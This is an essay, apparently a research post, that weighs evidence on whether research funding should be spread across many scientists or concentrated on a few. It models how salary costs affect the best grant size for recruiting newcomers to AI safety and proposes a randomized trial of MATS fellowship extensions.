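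In 2009, the American government's economic stimulus allowed the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute to fund applications that had missed its usual cut-off. Danthi and colleagues, cited in the review, compared 165 of these grants with 458 ordinary ones. The extra grants were smaller, with a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million, but produced about as many citations per million dollars. The institute seems to have lost little by funding applications further down its list, although this measure favors smaller grants if each additional dollar yields fewer citations.

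### Long funding for a few

The best-known evidence for supporting a few people generously is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. The institute gives its investigators long appointments, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants have shorter review cycles, fix more of the work in advance and are harder to renew after a failure.

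Azoulay's team weighted the NIH scientists so that as a group they resembled the Howard Hughes investigators, then compared how the two groups' output changed. The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new subjects.

Howard Hughes investigators also had generous funding, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement came from money, time or freedom. More high-impact papers per person doesn't necessarily mean more per dollar. An appointment that costs three times as much as an ordinary grant has to produce three times as many such papers to match the grant's value for money. The institute's selectors may also have recognised people who were about to improve, and matching on past achievements can't correct for that. Extra attention is a less likely explanation, since the status of an appointment raised citations to investigators'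 older papers only slightly and briefly.

These results are compatible with the Canadian ones. Fortin and Currie looked at how much money researchers received, while Azoulay and colleagues compared funding that also differed in its length and its tolerance of failure. A funder could act on both findings by giving many people moderate grants that last for years and don't depend on quick results.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a January 2025 article, gives three more arguments for concentrating funding: telescopes, particle accelerators and large databases are too expensive for small grants, small groups may interact too little to produce major advances, and equal funding may discourage the most productive researchers. Kieron Flanagan, a science policy lecturer at the University of Manchester, was more sceptical in Times Higher Education's *Concentrate cash, dilute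 impact, scientists warn*. He thought most arguments for concentration relied on common-sense ideas about economies of scale that don't necessarily apply to science, and perhaps also reflected the self-interest of elite researchers. The equipment argument is harder to dismiss, and it applies to safety experiments that need a lot of computing power.

### From dividing money to adding people

All these studies compare ways to divide money among people who are already scientists. Even the second researcher in each of Fortin and Currie's pairs had already won a grant, which most newcomers to AI safety have not. Suppose a funder gives half of an established researcher's grant to a newcomer. At b = 0.4, this increases total impact only if the newcomer achieves at least 32% as much as the established researcher would with the same money. At b = 0.75, the threshold is 68%.

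New people also need salaries. The Japanese grants did not pay the researcher in charge, and the Canadian grants covered expenses such as supplies, fieldwork and students. A small grant could support a lot of research because its holder already had an income. If a researcher's salary is $100,000 a year, doubling a $25,000 grant raises the total cost by 20%. At b = 0.4 it raises output by 32%, so the larger grant produces more output per dollar when salary is included.

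More generally, suppose each person costs a fixed amount S for salary, training and supervision, and then receives F for research. A budget of B supports B/(S + F) people, so

total impact ∝ B × F^b / (S + F)

For b below 1, this is largest when F = S × b/(1 − b). At b = 0.4, the funder should spend two thirds as much on each person's research as on the fixed costs, and at b = 0.75, three times as much. If adding a person had no fixed cost, the best grant would be as small as possible. Advocates of small grants reason roughly this way. Recruiting is the opposite case because most of the cost of a newcomer is fixed.

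A large university grant often pays for students and junior researchers, so the diminishing returns found in the grant studies may partly be diminishing returns to adding juniors under the same supervisor. Mongeon and colleagues mention earlier research by Henk Moed on Flemish universities, where publication productivity fell sharply in the departments with the most outside funding for research staff. Moed attributed this to young scientists taking up their seniors' time. Several studies in Aagaard's review favoured teams of about five to eight people. If AI safety is similar, recruits will add more when the field also finds new people to lead them than when its existing mentors take on larger groups.

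The outcomes carry over less well. Emerging keywords, like papers and citations, reward work that attracts attention, whether or not it makes AI safer.

AI safety programmes could run a better comparison themselves. MATS could randomly assign extensions of 6 to 12 months to fellows who qualify. Two years later, independent judges could assess everyone's work without knowing who had the longer extension. At σ = 1.5, about 75 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of impact. A 12-month extension would need to have roughly twice the impact of a six-month one to be as good a use of money. At its current size, MATS could find enough people in two cohorts.
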